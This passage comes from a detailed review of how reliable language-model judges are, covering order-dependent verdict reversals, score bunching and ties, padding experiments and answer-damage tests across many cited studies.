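| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 16.0% | 61.6% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 59.1% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 21.3% | 63.9% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 58.7% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 52.7% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 58.4% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 51.1% | 55% |

Kimi-K2.6 rarely reverses its verdict, but its consistent verdicts are wrong about 43 percent of the time. It detects differences between the texts, though often not the ones people care about. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reverses its verdict on most pairs, but it agrees with people on 72 of the 100 pairs where it is consistent. The margin of error is about nine points because there are so few pairs, but that rate is still well above Kimi-K2.6's. A developer who looked only at reversals would choose Kimi-K2.6, even though DeepSeek-V4-Flash is slightly more accurate overall.

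Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested whether reversals occur mainly between similar texts. They used 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability, so the size of the difference in each pair was known. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 66 percent of the closest pairs and 96 percent of the most different ones. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, was consistent on only 22 percent of all pairs. Yet its overall ranking correlated with the teachers' at 0.68, about as well as the ranking from GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78 percent of pairs.

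Brocai and Becker argue that reversals on close pairs do little harm when the goal is to rank many texts, because these errors tend to cancel out. Reversals on pairs of very different texts are a much better sign of a poor judge. But a developer comparing two good versions of the same model mostly has close pairs, and a judge that reverses its verdict on those provides no useful information.

### Newer judges and other reports

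Several later studies tested newer judges on research reports. These studies used different texts and labels from LongJudgeBench, so their results can't show how much better a newer model would do on it.

The most favorable result comes from *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.5 compared 80 pairs of reports from seven deep research systems and agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of them (83.75 percent). A more elaborate procedure, with separate criteria and links to the relevant passages, raised this only to 69 pairs. These pairs were probably easier to judge than many in LongJudgeBench, because the researchers deliberately included pairs with large differences in quality. The systems' average scores ranged from 39 to 84 out of 100. Only one member of the project team judged each pair, so the study can't show how often two people would agree.

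GPT-5.5 also reversed its verdicts less often than most judges in LongJudgeBench. When it compared reports on individual criteria, it named opposite winners in the two orders 6.5 percent of the time. But it could declare a tie instead of choosing by position, and for most criteria it received the same prepared extracts in both orders.

GPT-5.5 did less well in a smaller test. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compared its verdicts on ten pairs of AI-written research reports with those of 50 people who had graduate training. GPT-5.5 matched individual verdicts 68 percent of the time and the majority verdict on eight of the ten pairs. The experts agreed with each other even less often, so the pairs were hard for people too. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), replacing one human rater of scientific surveys with an LLM judge lowered agreement within the group only slightly, from a Fleiss's kappa of 0.658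 to 0.640.

Language-model judges have more trouble when some of the texts are by people. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected about 3,000 expert judgments of literature reviews, some from published human work and others from AI systems. A Qwen3-235B judge agreed with the experts' overall preference 60.6 percent of the time, while experts agreed with one another 86.1 percent. The experts ranked the human reviews first among ten sources, but the judge ranked them eighth. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it mistook the fluent style of language models for quality.

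Newer judges did better on the same data. The rank correlation with the experts' ordering of the ten sources was 0.47 for Qwen3-235B, 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding relevant examples of expert judgments to the prompt raised the correlation to 0.95 for GPT-5.4 and 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But ranking ten sources over hundreds of comparisons is much easier than judging a single close pair, because many of the errors cancel out.

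Judges are also more dependable when the question is narrow. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), Huang, Yan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check whether reports covered specific facts and relationships, and its verdicts matched human labels with a macro-F1 of 0.89. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) checked whether humanitarian situation reports contained particular kinds of information. Four recent judges agreed with human labels on 79 to 91 percent of items, but only Gemini 3.7 Flash scored above 0.7 when agreement was corrected for chance.

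The clearest evidence about small differences comes from a second experiment in CompareDR. Wu and colleagues took 40 reports and made three revisions of each, one better, one worse and one of equal quality. The changes mostly affected the analysis, qualifications and presentation, while the facts and topics stayed the same. When the judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored each report by itself, it identified 6 of the 40 improvements and 14 of the 40 degradations. When it also compared reports directly, it identified 32 improvements but only 19 degradations. The researchers used these same reports to choose the threshold for calling two scores equal, so results on new reports would probably be somewhat worse.

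## Scores that bunch together and verdicts of a tie

In the CompareDR experiment, direct comparisons revealed many improvements that the judge's separate scores didn't show. This may be partly because a judge usually has to choose its score from a few whole numbers.

### Two answers, one score

Before a language model writes a score, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The score is then either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities. Suppose a judge uses a scale from 1 to 5 and arrives at the following probabilities for two answers:

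| Score | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| **Most likely score** | **4** | **4** |
| **Weighted average** | **4.1** | **4.3** |

Both answers receive a 4, although the judge leans further toward a 5 for answer B. The weighted average recovers this difference by multiplying each score by its probability and adding up the products:

A: 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.70 + 5 × 0.20 = 4.1

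B: 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.35 = 4.3

With one random score drawn for each answer, the two would tie 49.5 percent of the time, B would win 34 percent of the time and A would win 16.5 percent of the time. Averages of many random scores would approach 4.1 and 4.3, but each answer would need about 60 scores before the gap of 0.2 was twice its standard error. The token probabilities give the same averages after one call to the model.

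*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that the average of the judge's score distribution consistently beat the most likely score, whether the judge saw one answer, two or a whole list. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that scores based on the full distribution usually did better. But no single score range was best for every judge and dataset.

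Averaging helps only if the probabilities contain information about quality. A judge that writes out its reasoning first often gives nearly all the probability to one score. The averages for two answers might then be 4.0004 and 4.0007, a gap that an irrelevant detail of wording could easily cause. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that reasoning made the average and the most likely score nearly the same. Leaving out the reasoning often improved the results, in one case by 6.5 percentage points when the average was used.

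Averaging also adds noise when two answers are equally good. Two averages are almost never identical, so one answer almost always wins, even when the difference is meaningless. A developer who wants ties has to choose a threshold, such as a gap below 0.1, and test it on pairs that people consider equal.

A tie can be a correct verdict or a missed difference. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tests for both. In some of its pairs, the two answers have the same substance and only one has citation-like decoration, so the judge should declare a tie. In others, both answers reach the correct conclusion but one supports it more fully, so a tie means the judge missed a real difference.

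### Scores crowded near the top

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how often separate scores fail to distinguish two responses. They sampled 5,000 prompts, each with one response that GPT-4 had preferred and one it had rejected. Twelve judges scored every response by itself, without a reference answer, on scales from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 10. Each judge scored each response ten times at temperature 0.7.

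Most scores were near the top of the ten-point scale. Preferred responses often averaged above 8, while Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained as a judge, gave even rejected responses averages between 7 and 8. The scores also varied from run to run. The most consistent judges gave a response its most common score in 70 to 80 percent of runs, and the least consistent did so in 40 to 50 percent. When nearly all scores lie between 7 and 9, a random change of one point can easily erase or reverse a difference between two responses.

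Girrbach and colleagues report two kinds of agreement with GPT-4's preferences. Strict agreement is the share of pairs in which the preferred response got the higher score. Lenient agreement also counts equal scores as correct. Subtracting strict from lenient agreement gives the share of ties, and subtracting lenient agreement from 100 gives the share of pairs in the wrong order (all figures in percent):

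| Judge and scale | Strict | Lenient | Ties | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1 | 92.6 | 42.5 | 7.4 |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2 | 88.3 | 27.1 | 11.7 |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9 | 85.9 | 69.0 | 14.1 |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3 | 68.1 | 33.8 | 31.9 |

Lenient agreement can be very misleading. A judge that gave every response a 4 would reach 100 percent.

The ten-point scale produced fewer ties for both judges, but only Llama benefited. Its ties fell by 15.4 percentage points, of which 11.1 became correct verdicts and 4.3 wrong ones. The finer scale brought out differences that Llama had detected. InternLM's ties fell by 35.2 points, but 17.4 became correct verdicts and 17.8 wrong ones, which is no better than chance. Even on the five-point scale, InternLM was right on only about 55 percent of the pairs to which it gave different scores, compared with 87 percent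 for Llama, so InternLM probably had not detected the correct difference in most of the pairs it tied.

### What the remedies gained

Girrbach and colleagues tested three ways to get finer scores from the same models:

- **Weighted average:** The judge gives a score, and the researchers average over the probabilities of the score tokens.
- **Probability of "yes":** The judge has to say whether the response is good, and the probability of "yes" becomes the score.
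- **Probe:** A small classifier learns to predict quality from the judge's internal activations at the point where the score would appear.

The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over ten collections of response pairs in which one response was clearly preferred. For the ordinary ten-point scores, the researchers broke ties at random, so a tied pair counts as half right on average.

| Judge | Ordinary score | Weighted average | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
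|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74 | 80 | 76 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 | 80 | 75 | – |
| Selene-1 70B | 78 | 82 | 74 | – |
| Qwen3 14B | 74 | 64 | 78 | 78 |
| Prometheus 7B | 66 | 0 | 7 | 73 |

The weighted average added 4 to 6 points for three of the five judges. The probability of "yes" did worse than ordinary scores for Llama and Selene-1, and the first two methods both failed for Prometheus, which didn't follow the new prompts. Its accuracy of 0 must mean it produced no usable scores, since random scores would be right about half the time. The averages therefore don't support the claim by Girrbach and colleagues that the first two methods consistently match or exceed ordinary scores.

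The weighted average also failed for Qwen3 14B. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities, but the cause could be simpler. Some models write 10 as two tokens, "1" and "0", and a formula that reads only the first would count the highest score as the lowest.

The gains were small for long-form answers. On one of the ten collections, 1,059 pairs from the study by Xu and colleagues, the weighted average improved accuracy by 1 to 3 points for the four judges that could use it, which could be due to chance. The probe lowered Phi-4's accuracy from 76 to 67 percent.

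Averaging also seems to recover only a modest share of the differences that ordinary scores miss. On pairs from the same source as the 5,000 prompts, it raised Llama's accuracy from 73 to 75 percent. Llama's ordinary scores were tied on about 27 percent of these pairs. If averaging changed the results only for tied pairs, it ordered about 57 percent of them correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Because the published accuracies are rounded, the figure could be anywhere from about 54 to 61 percent, which is still a small improvement.

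The benefit was larger when the judges had to rank responses from 22 models to the same prompt. Llama's rank correlation with GPT-5-mini rose from 0.30 to 0.45, and Selene-1's rose from 0.40 to 0.48. Since GPT-5-mini is also a language model, these gains don't show that the judges agree more closely with people.

### Passages that win only in one position

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, studied short search passages, not long-form answers. Four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, judged how relevant passages were to search queries that already had human relevance judgments. In the pairwise test, the models had to choose the more relevant passage and couldn't declare a tie. Yu and colleagues tested each pair in both orders and recorded a tie when the two verdicts contradicted each other.

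Reported tie rates range from about 24 to over 45 percent. The lowest rate is probably a misprint, because that model's correct, wrong and tied pairs add up to only 94 percent, and a tie rate of 30 percent would fit. When Yu and colleagues excluded ties, accuracy was 85 to 93 percent. They conclude that the models are reliable when they express a clear preference and mostly fail by missing differences in quality.

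The high accuracy is partly a result of how the study defines ties, however. Suppose a judge is right with probability a on each comparison, and its errors in the two orders are independent. Then

ties = 2a(1 − a)

accuracy without ties = a² / (a² + (1 − a)²)

A judge that is right 75 percent of the time would have ties on 37.5 percent of pairs and be right on 90 percent of the rest. The four models performed much like this. If each tie counts as half right, their accuracy on single comparisons was 72 to 77 percent. Excluding ties removes many of the pairs on which a judge made a mistake, so its accuracy on the remaining pairs is a poor guide to how it would do with a single verdict per pair.

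Token probabilities may not help much with these ties. On about 75 percent of the tied pairs, the models gave more than 0.95 probability to their choice in both orders. If a judge gives passage A 0.97 when A comes first and passage B 0.96 when B comes first, A's average probability is (0.97 + 0.04) / 2, or 0.505. A would win by a tiny margin, and Yu and colleagues didn't test whether such margins mean anything.

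When the models labelled passages one at a time on a scale from 0 to 3, they gave 45 to 67 percent of them a higher label than people had, and 5 to 12 percent a lower one. To find out what raises the labels, Yu and colleagues took passages that both people and the model considered irrelevant and inserted one sentence at the beginning. For the query "do goldfish grow", they used these sentences:

| Inserted sentence | Content | Typical result |
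|---|---|---|
| Answer without the query's words | Orange fish of this family keep getting bigger under suitable conditions | Mostly 1 or 2, rarely 3 |
| The query's words without an answer | "Goldfish" and "grow" are an example of word grouping | Higher labels from some models, mostly still 0 from Qwen |
| The query itself | "do goldfish grow" | Often 3, especially from Gemma; Mistral and Qwen were more resistant |

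A label of 1 or 2 is defensible for a passage with one useful sentence. But the other two insertions add nothing a searcher could use, and repeating the question sometimes earned a higher label than answering it. Krishna and colleagues found that ROUGE-L also rewards repeating the question.

Length also had some effect. Summaries consistently received lower labels than the original passages, and passages with low labels received higher ones when lengthened. Gemini-2.5-Flash both wrote these versions and checked that their meaning hadn't changed, so some may have lost or gained information unnoticed.

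These results show that small models can mistake matching words for relevance, but a stronger judge might not make the same mistake with a long explanation, where one inserted sentence is a much smaller part of the text.

### Three legal judgments with nearly the same mark

Rounding can't explain every case of bunched scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a legal judgment. The official examining committee marked the drafts, and so did GPT-4o, which received a rubric based on the official criteria and a list of correct answers.

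The marks appear in the order GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a much smaller Polish model:

| Criterion | Committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment (maximum 20) | 18, 10, 1 | 15, 18, 15 |
| Use of legal provisions (maximum 30) | 0, 0, 0 | 28, 28, 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (maximum 30) | 5, 8, 4 | 27, 27, 25 |
| Total, including other criteria (maximum 100) | 37, 30, 8 | 88, 90, 85 |

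The committee's totals for the three drafts differ by up to 29 points, and GPT-4o's by only 5. The committee gave every draft less than the 50 points needed to pass, but GPT-4o's marks were far above 50.

GPT-4o's marks were too high and too close together, which are separate problems. On legal provisions, GPT-4o and the committee each gave the two drafts equal marks, so subtracting 28 points from each of GPT-4o's marks would correct them. On structure, the committee gave 18 points to GPT-4.1 and 1 to Bielik, but GPT-4o gave both 15, and no adjustment of the scale can recover a difference from two equal marks.

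GPT-4o had 21 possible marks for structure, more than enough to distinguish the drafts. The committee found that Bielik's draft lacked a complete header and didn't properly identify the parties. GPT-4o either missed such defects or gave them little weight. According to Karp and colleagues, GPT-4o's feedback concentrated on surface features, and the committee had also found the drafts convincing at first.

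The experiment used only three drafts and one judge, so it can't show how common this failure is. The committee also knew that language models had written the drafts. That may have lowered all its marks, but it hardly explains the large gap the committee saw between GPT-4.1 and Bielik.

### Too many ties and too few

These findings seem to conflict with LFQA-E, where judges that could declare a tie almost never did so, even on pairs that people considered equal. But the experiments produced and counted ties in different ways:

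| Experiment | What the judge did | What counted as a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Girrbach and colleagues | Scored each response by itself | Equal scores |
| Yu and colleagues | Chose between two passages, in both orders | Contradictory choices |
| Fan and colleagues (LFQA-E) | Compared two answers with a reference | An explicit verdict of "tie" |

The tasks, judges and texts also differed, so these studies alone can't show which difference matters most. The best evidence comes from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), which used the same version of GPT-5 to judge the same 7,000 pairs of responses in two ways. GPT-5 first scored each response by itself from 0 to 100, then compared the two responses in each pair and could choose A, B or a tie.

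| Method | Ties | Agreement with the reference scores when there was no tie |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% |

Although GPT-5 could use any whole number up to 100, it used only about 20 different scores. It gave both responses the same score on 3,662 pairs where the dataset's reference scores favored one. When GPT-5 compared the responses directly, it picked a winner on 97.9 percent of these pairs, and its accuracy was 78.5 percent. Accuracy was 66.3 percent when the reference scores were close and 94.1 percent when they were far apart. GPT-5 could therefore detect many differences that did not appear in its separate scores.

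But the direct comparison probably produced too few ties. The percentages imply that about 520 pairs were tied in both GPT-5's scores and the reference scores. GPT-5 can have called at most about 200 of these ties when it compared the responses directly. So although GPT-5 missed many real differences when it scored the responses, in direct comparison it named winners between responses with equal reference scores.

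Human tie rates suggest that neither extreme is realistic. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that the median tie rate for a pair of models in Chatbot Arena was 11.4 percent, and 21.1 percent for closely matched models. The right rate for Landesberg's pairs may be different, since 500 of them were easy pairs that included a deliberately unhelpful response.

Landesberg's experiment shows that the judging format alone can greatly change the number of ties, but not which part of the format is responsible. In the direct comparison, GPT-5 saw both responses at once and gave a verdict instead of a number. Asking it to score two responses side by side would help separate these effects. Landesberg also tested whether a coarser scale matters by forcing the scores into 20 levels. The results barely changed, but GPT-5 was already using about 20 levels, so this was a weak test.

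Scoring responses separately can still work better than comparing them directly. In a small pilot with a limited token budget, GPT-5 was better at finding the best of four responses when it scored each one separately than when it compared every pair.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found further evidence that scores and comparisons diverge most when answers are close. They used six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy set, the answers came from models of very different ability, and in the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5-Chat's scores and direct comparisons favored the same answer on 77.7 percent of the easy pairs but only 41.5 percent of the hard ones. If both methods picked a winner at random in every pair, they would agree half the time, so the lower figure suggests that many hard pairs tied on scores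 but had a winner in direct comparison, or the reverse.

The judges in that study could declare a tie, yet their verdicts on close pairs often depended on the order of the answers. GPT-5-Chat's two verdicts were inconsistent on 14 percent of the easy pairs and 44 percent of the hard ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 7 and 25 percent. Some of the ties missing from LFQA-E may also be hidden by verdicts that depend on the order, which a single comparison can't reveal.

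Other explanations for LFQA-E's missing ties remain untested. The reference answer may lead a judge to look for small differences in coverage, but every judge that Fan and colleagues tested received one. The wording of the tie option could also matter, and a judge might declare more ties if the prompt included guidance on which differences are small enough to ignore.

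## Experiments that pad an answer with repeated or irrelevant text

In the study by Jahan and colleagues, GPT-4o usually chose the longer answer when it contradicted the human labels, but that answer may also have been clearer or more complete. A padding experiment is a perturbation test that removes this uncertainty by adding only useless text to an answer. The padded version still contains everything in the original, so any systematic difference between the verdicts must come from the added text.

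That reasoning holds only if the added text is useless. A copied paragraph is, but filler in real model outputs is usually fluent and on topic, and a language model asked to write such filler may add something helpful or garble the original. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), graduate students therefore compared 250 answers with wordier versions to check whether the edits had changed their quality. A judge's scores can also vary between runs, so researchers should score the unpadded answer twice.

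### The repetitive-list test

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early padding test that used 23 model answers containing a numbered list. The researchers had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the new list in front of the old one, so a list of five points became a list of ten that made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the longer version.

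Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3 percent), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7 percent). All three judges declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so their failures came from not recognizing rephrased repetition.

A tie counted as a pass, just like a win for the shorter answer, so the test can't show whether GPT-4 penalized the repetition. With so few answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 27 percent.

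### Padding short student responses

*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) studies a system that scores a test of students' personal and professional skills. One question describes two friends who clash over a strict schedule for a group project, and asks how they could have worked better with the group. GPT-5 models look for signs of the relevant skill in each response, such as ways of resolving the conflict. A regression trained on human ratings then converts these signs into a score from 1 to 5.

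Walsh and Ivan drew 545 responses from 318 students, spread fairly evenly across the score range, and added four kinds of text:

| Added text | Average words | Average score | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 | – |
| A copy of the whole response | 107.4 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 61.6 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A restatement of the scenario | 95.7 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
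| A stock phrase | 66.0 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

Copying the response lowered the average score by 0.29 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation (a ratio known as Cohen's d). Restating the scenario made the responses 77 percent longer and left the average almost unchanged. Walsh and Ivan contrast these results with those of an earlier neural scoring system, whose scores rose by 0.93 points on a six-point scale when researchers duplicated the text.

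The stock phrase was "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner." Some of the extra credit may be deserved, since the phrase expresses a relevant attitude. But the standard deviation also fell from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that weak responses gained more than strong ones. A student with little to say might therefore benefit from memorizing such a sentence.

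Walsh and Ivan also paired responses with the wrong questions. The average score fell from 3.11 to 2.38 when the new question tested the same skill (d = −0.62) and to 1.69 when it tested a different one (d = −1.33). The share of responses that got the lowest possible score rose from 3.7 percent to 13.2 percent and 35.0 percent, respectively. This experiment replaced the whole answer, so it doesn't show what happens when a good answer contains some off-topic material.

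Both authors work for Acuity Insights, the company that administers the test, so they have an interest in a favorable result. The responses were also shorter than most long-form answers. The regression uses only the features that the GPT-5 models extract, so filler has fewer ways to influence the score than it would with a judge that scores the answer as a whole.

### Robust or insensitive?

As with the stale-bread answers, whether an unchanged score is correct depends on the criterion. The restated scenario should not affect the score if only the student's skills count, but if concision counts too, the system failed to penalize about 42 useless words in a 96-word response. The off-topic results rule out the possibility that a response's content has little effect on its score.

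Walsh and Ivan call the system robust because their test isn't meant to assess writing. By that standard, the penalty for copying a response looks like an error, since the copy shows the same skills as the original. But they welcome the penalty as a sign that precise responses matter. Both interpretations can be right only if copying makes a response harder to follow and restating the scenario doesn't.

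To help determine whether a judge misses filler or detects it and ignores it, researchers could have the judge score the same padded answers twice, once on content alone and once on both content and concision. If the scores stay the same, the judge is insensitive to filler, at least when a prompt simply asks for concision. If they drop only when the prompt asks for concision, the judge can detect filler and ignore it when only content counts.

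Individual scores can also change without changing the average, for example if 100 responses gain half a point and another 100 lose half a point.

### A small judge in four languages

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, a much weaker judge than the GPT-5 models. The experiment padded a reference answer by repeating sentences at the end. The judge saw the original and the padded version and could choose either or declare a tie.

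KC used ten answers in each language, two levels of padding and both orders of presentation, which makes 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 trials. The published rates therefore correspond to these counts:

| Language | Padded answer preferred | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7.5% | 3 of 40 |
| Arabic | 17.5% | 7 of 40 |
| Swahili | 17.5% | 7 of 40 |
| Hindi | 25% | 10 of 40 |

KC concludes that padding is significantly more likely to mislead the judge in Hindi than in English, but the difference is only seven trials. If the trials were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7 percent of the time. Each answer appears in four trials, so they aren't independent, and the evidence is weaker still. KC does warn that ten answers per language are too few for stable estimates.

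There is also a problem with the amount of padding. For a severity s, the printed formula for the number of repeated sentences is

repeated sentences = s × (0.5 + s), rounded up

At the two severities in the experiment, this gives

s = 0.3: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, rounded up to 1

s = 0.6: 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.66, rounded up to 1

As printed, the formula adds one sentence at both levels, but it may be missing a factor for the number of sentences in the answer. With that factor, a ten-sentence answer would gain three sentences at the lower level and seven at the higher one. If the program follows the printed formula, the experiment tested only a single repeated sentence, and the two levels hardly differ.

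The low English rate doesn't show that the judge penalized repetition either. The rates count only wins for the padded answer, so the other 37 English trials could include many ties.

### Filler that sounds relevant

Copied sentences are easy to spot, and wordy model outputs more often contain new sentences that say little. Researchers usually ask another model to write this kind of padding. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), for example, prompts a model to add text that is relevant to the topic but repeats the meaning of the original.

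For the expanded answers in *Judging the Judges*, Gemini 2.5 Flash added elaboration but was supposed to add no new facts. The originals averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. The study tested several prompts, and three of them gave these results, where a positive number means a preference for the longer answer:

| Judge | Plain prompt | Reasoning before the verdict | Reasoning and a rubric, in both orders |
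|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Four of the five judges favored the longer answer more strongly under both of the more elaborate prompts, which called for more careful judging. The rubric covered accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, but not brevity, and an expanded answer can easily look more complete or deeper. With 50 pairs, each number has a margin of error of up to 0.28, so the shift for any one judge is uncertain.

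The paper lists among its main claims that all models showed a negative bias on these pairs, but its own results for Llama and the two Gemini models contradict this. The pairs are also flawed because in 16 of the 50, the supposedly expanded answer was shorter than the original. The study scored pairs by actual length, so the "longer" answer in those 16 was the unpadded original, which a judge might have had good reason to prefer.

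In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues compared models' choices with people's. They had GPT-4o lengthen answers to 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, then rewrite each long version back into a short one. Both versions in a pair had been rewritten, so signs of rewriting alone couldn't explain a preference. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

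The models preferred the longer version about 60 percent of the time. Among the five features in the study, LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. The human labels matter here because the rewrites added information as well as length. In the paper's example, the short answer says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one also recommends 30 minutes of aerobic exercise a day and mentions resistance training and the stress hormone cortisol. A reader could reasonably prefer it for those details.

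### Padding the worse answer

Filler might also help a flawed answer beat a correct one. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of explanations of three to five sentences, one correct and one with a deliberate error. GPT-4o expanded only the flawed explanation, to about twice its length. The researchers also made a control version with polished style and a length within 20 percent of the original.

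They report how often a judge was right on both the plain pair and the altered pair. This mixes the effect of padding with errors the judge would have made anyway, but the polished version helps separate them. A judge that was right on both the plain and polished versions of 73.9 percent of the pairs must have been right on at least 73.9 percent of the plain ones. If it was right on both the plain and padded versions of only 32.2 percent, padding must have turned a correct verdict into a wrong one on at least 41.7 percent of the pairs. These are the results for all seven judges, in percent:

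| Judge | Right on plain and polished | Right on plain and padded | Minimum share turned wrong by padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.8 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4 | 66.4 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.9 | 10.6 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.5 | 70.6 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 20.4 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 73.9 | 32.2 | 41.7 |

Llama's result fits the strong preference for longer answers that the same model showed in *Judging the Judges*, but it comes from 245 unusually hard pairs, chosen from 2,092 because at least one of the seven judges had got them wrong. On the full set, most judges were right more than 90 percent of the time on most measures. The expansion may also have corrected some errors. A quarter of the full set consists of answers that leave out an essential condition, which a model asked to elaborate might restore.

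A judge can score high on this test without penalizing filler. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have found the error in the flawed answer and ignored the padding.

Li and colleagues also added about 50% to the length of the worse answers in JudgeBench, an existing set of questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They released the individual verdicts but left the results out of their tables.

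### Padding whole research reports

*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the longest texts in these experiments, 30 research reports on financial topics. It added 40 percent more text to them, either irrelevant passages from another kind of research or duplicates of the report's own paragraphs. Two judges then scored, from 0 to 100, how completely the reports covered the required analyses.

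Scoring the original reports a second time turned out to be essential. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave the unchanged reports 2.5 points less than before. Its scores for the padded reports were 1.4 and 2.1 points below the first scores, which would have looked like a small penalty for filler. Compared with the second scoring, there was no penalty (95 percent intervals in brackets):

| Judge | Irrelevant text | Duplicated paragraphs |
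|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.1 (−0.9 to 3.2) | +0.5 (−1.3 to 2.5) |
| GPT-6-luna | +0.8 (−1.4 to 3.0) | 0.0 (−2.1 to 2.1) |

The study also shows how much a comparison of unaltered reports can differ from a padding test. Longer unaltered reports scored higher. For DeepSeek, the score rose by 9.2 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of length, so a report 40 percent longer should score 9.2 × ln(1.4), or about 3.1 points, higher. Duplicating paragraphs added only 0.5 points, and the interval excludes 3.1. Longer reports evidently scored higher at least partly because they contained more of the required analyses. For irrelevant text, the interval just includes 3.1, so a modest reward for length remains possible.

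The scoring method makes a penalty for filler unlikely. The judge selects the passages that address each analytical question, then checks whether they contain the required points. It can leave irrelevant passages unselected, but the formula doesn't deduct points for them. The result is therefore useful for measuring coverage, but of little use for judging whether a report wastes the reader's time.

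Wang and colleagues didn't test filler that expands on the report's own topic without adding content. This kind of filler is the hardest to recognize and probably the most common in model-written reports. The experiments with fluent, on-topic filler used much shorter answers. Neither their results nor those for unrelated text in long reports show how judges treat on-topic filler in long reports.

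*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) argues that a judge reading a complete report often misses redundancy. It proposes having the judge score every pair of paragraphs for overlap, then using the average as the report's redundancy score. Comparing two paragraphs at a time should make repetition easier to notice, but averaging the scores can hide it again. If someone appended a copy of each paragraph to a report with 20 distinct paragraphs, only 20 of the resulting 780 pairs (2.6 percent) would contain a paragraph and its copy, so the average would barely change even though half the report would be redundant.

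## Experiments that damage an answer and check whether the score falls

A damage experiment is a perturbation test that makes a good answer worse, for example by deleting the sentence about starch from an answer about why bread goes stale. If the score doesn't fall, the judge has missed a real difference. The experimenter already knows which version is better, so nobody has to compare every pair by hand.

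These experiments work only if the edit makes the answer worse by the judge's own criterion, which can be hard to ensure. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn correct answers into four increasingly false versions. One question asks whom the United States won its independence from. The mildest edit moves the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5. The next two change the year and turn the federal holiday into an unofficial event. Only the last changes the answer to the question, by replacing British rule with Spanish rule. A judge that checks every fact should lower its score each time, but one that checks only whether the text answers the question could reasonably keep its score unchanged until the last edit.

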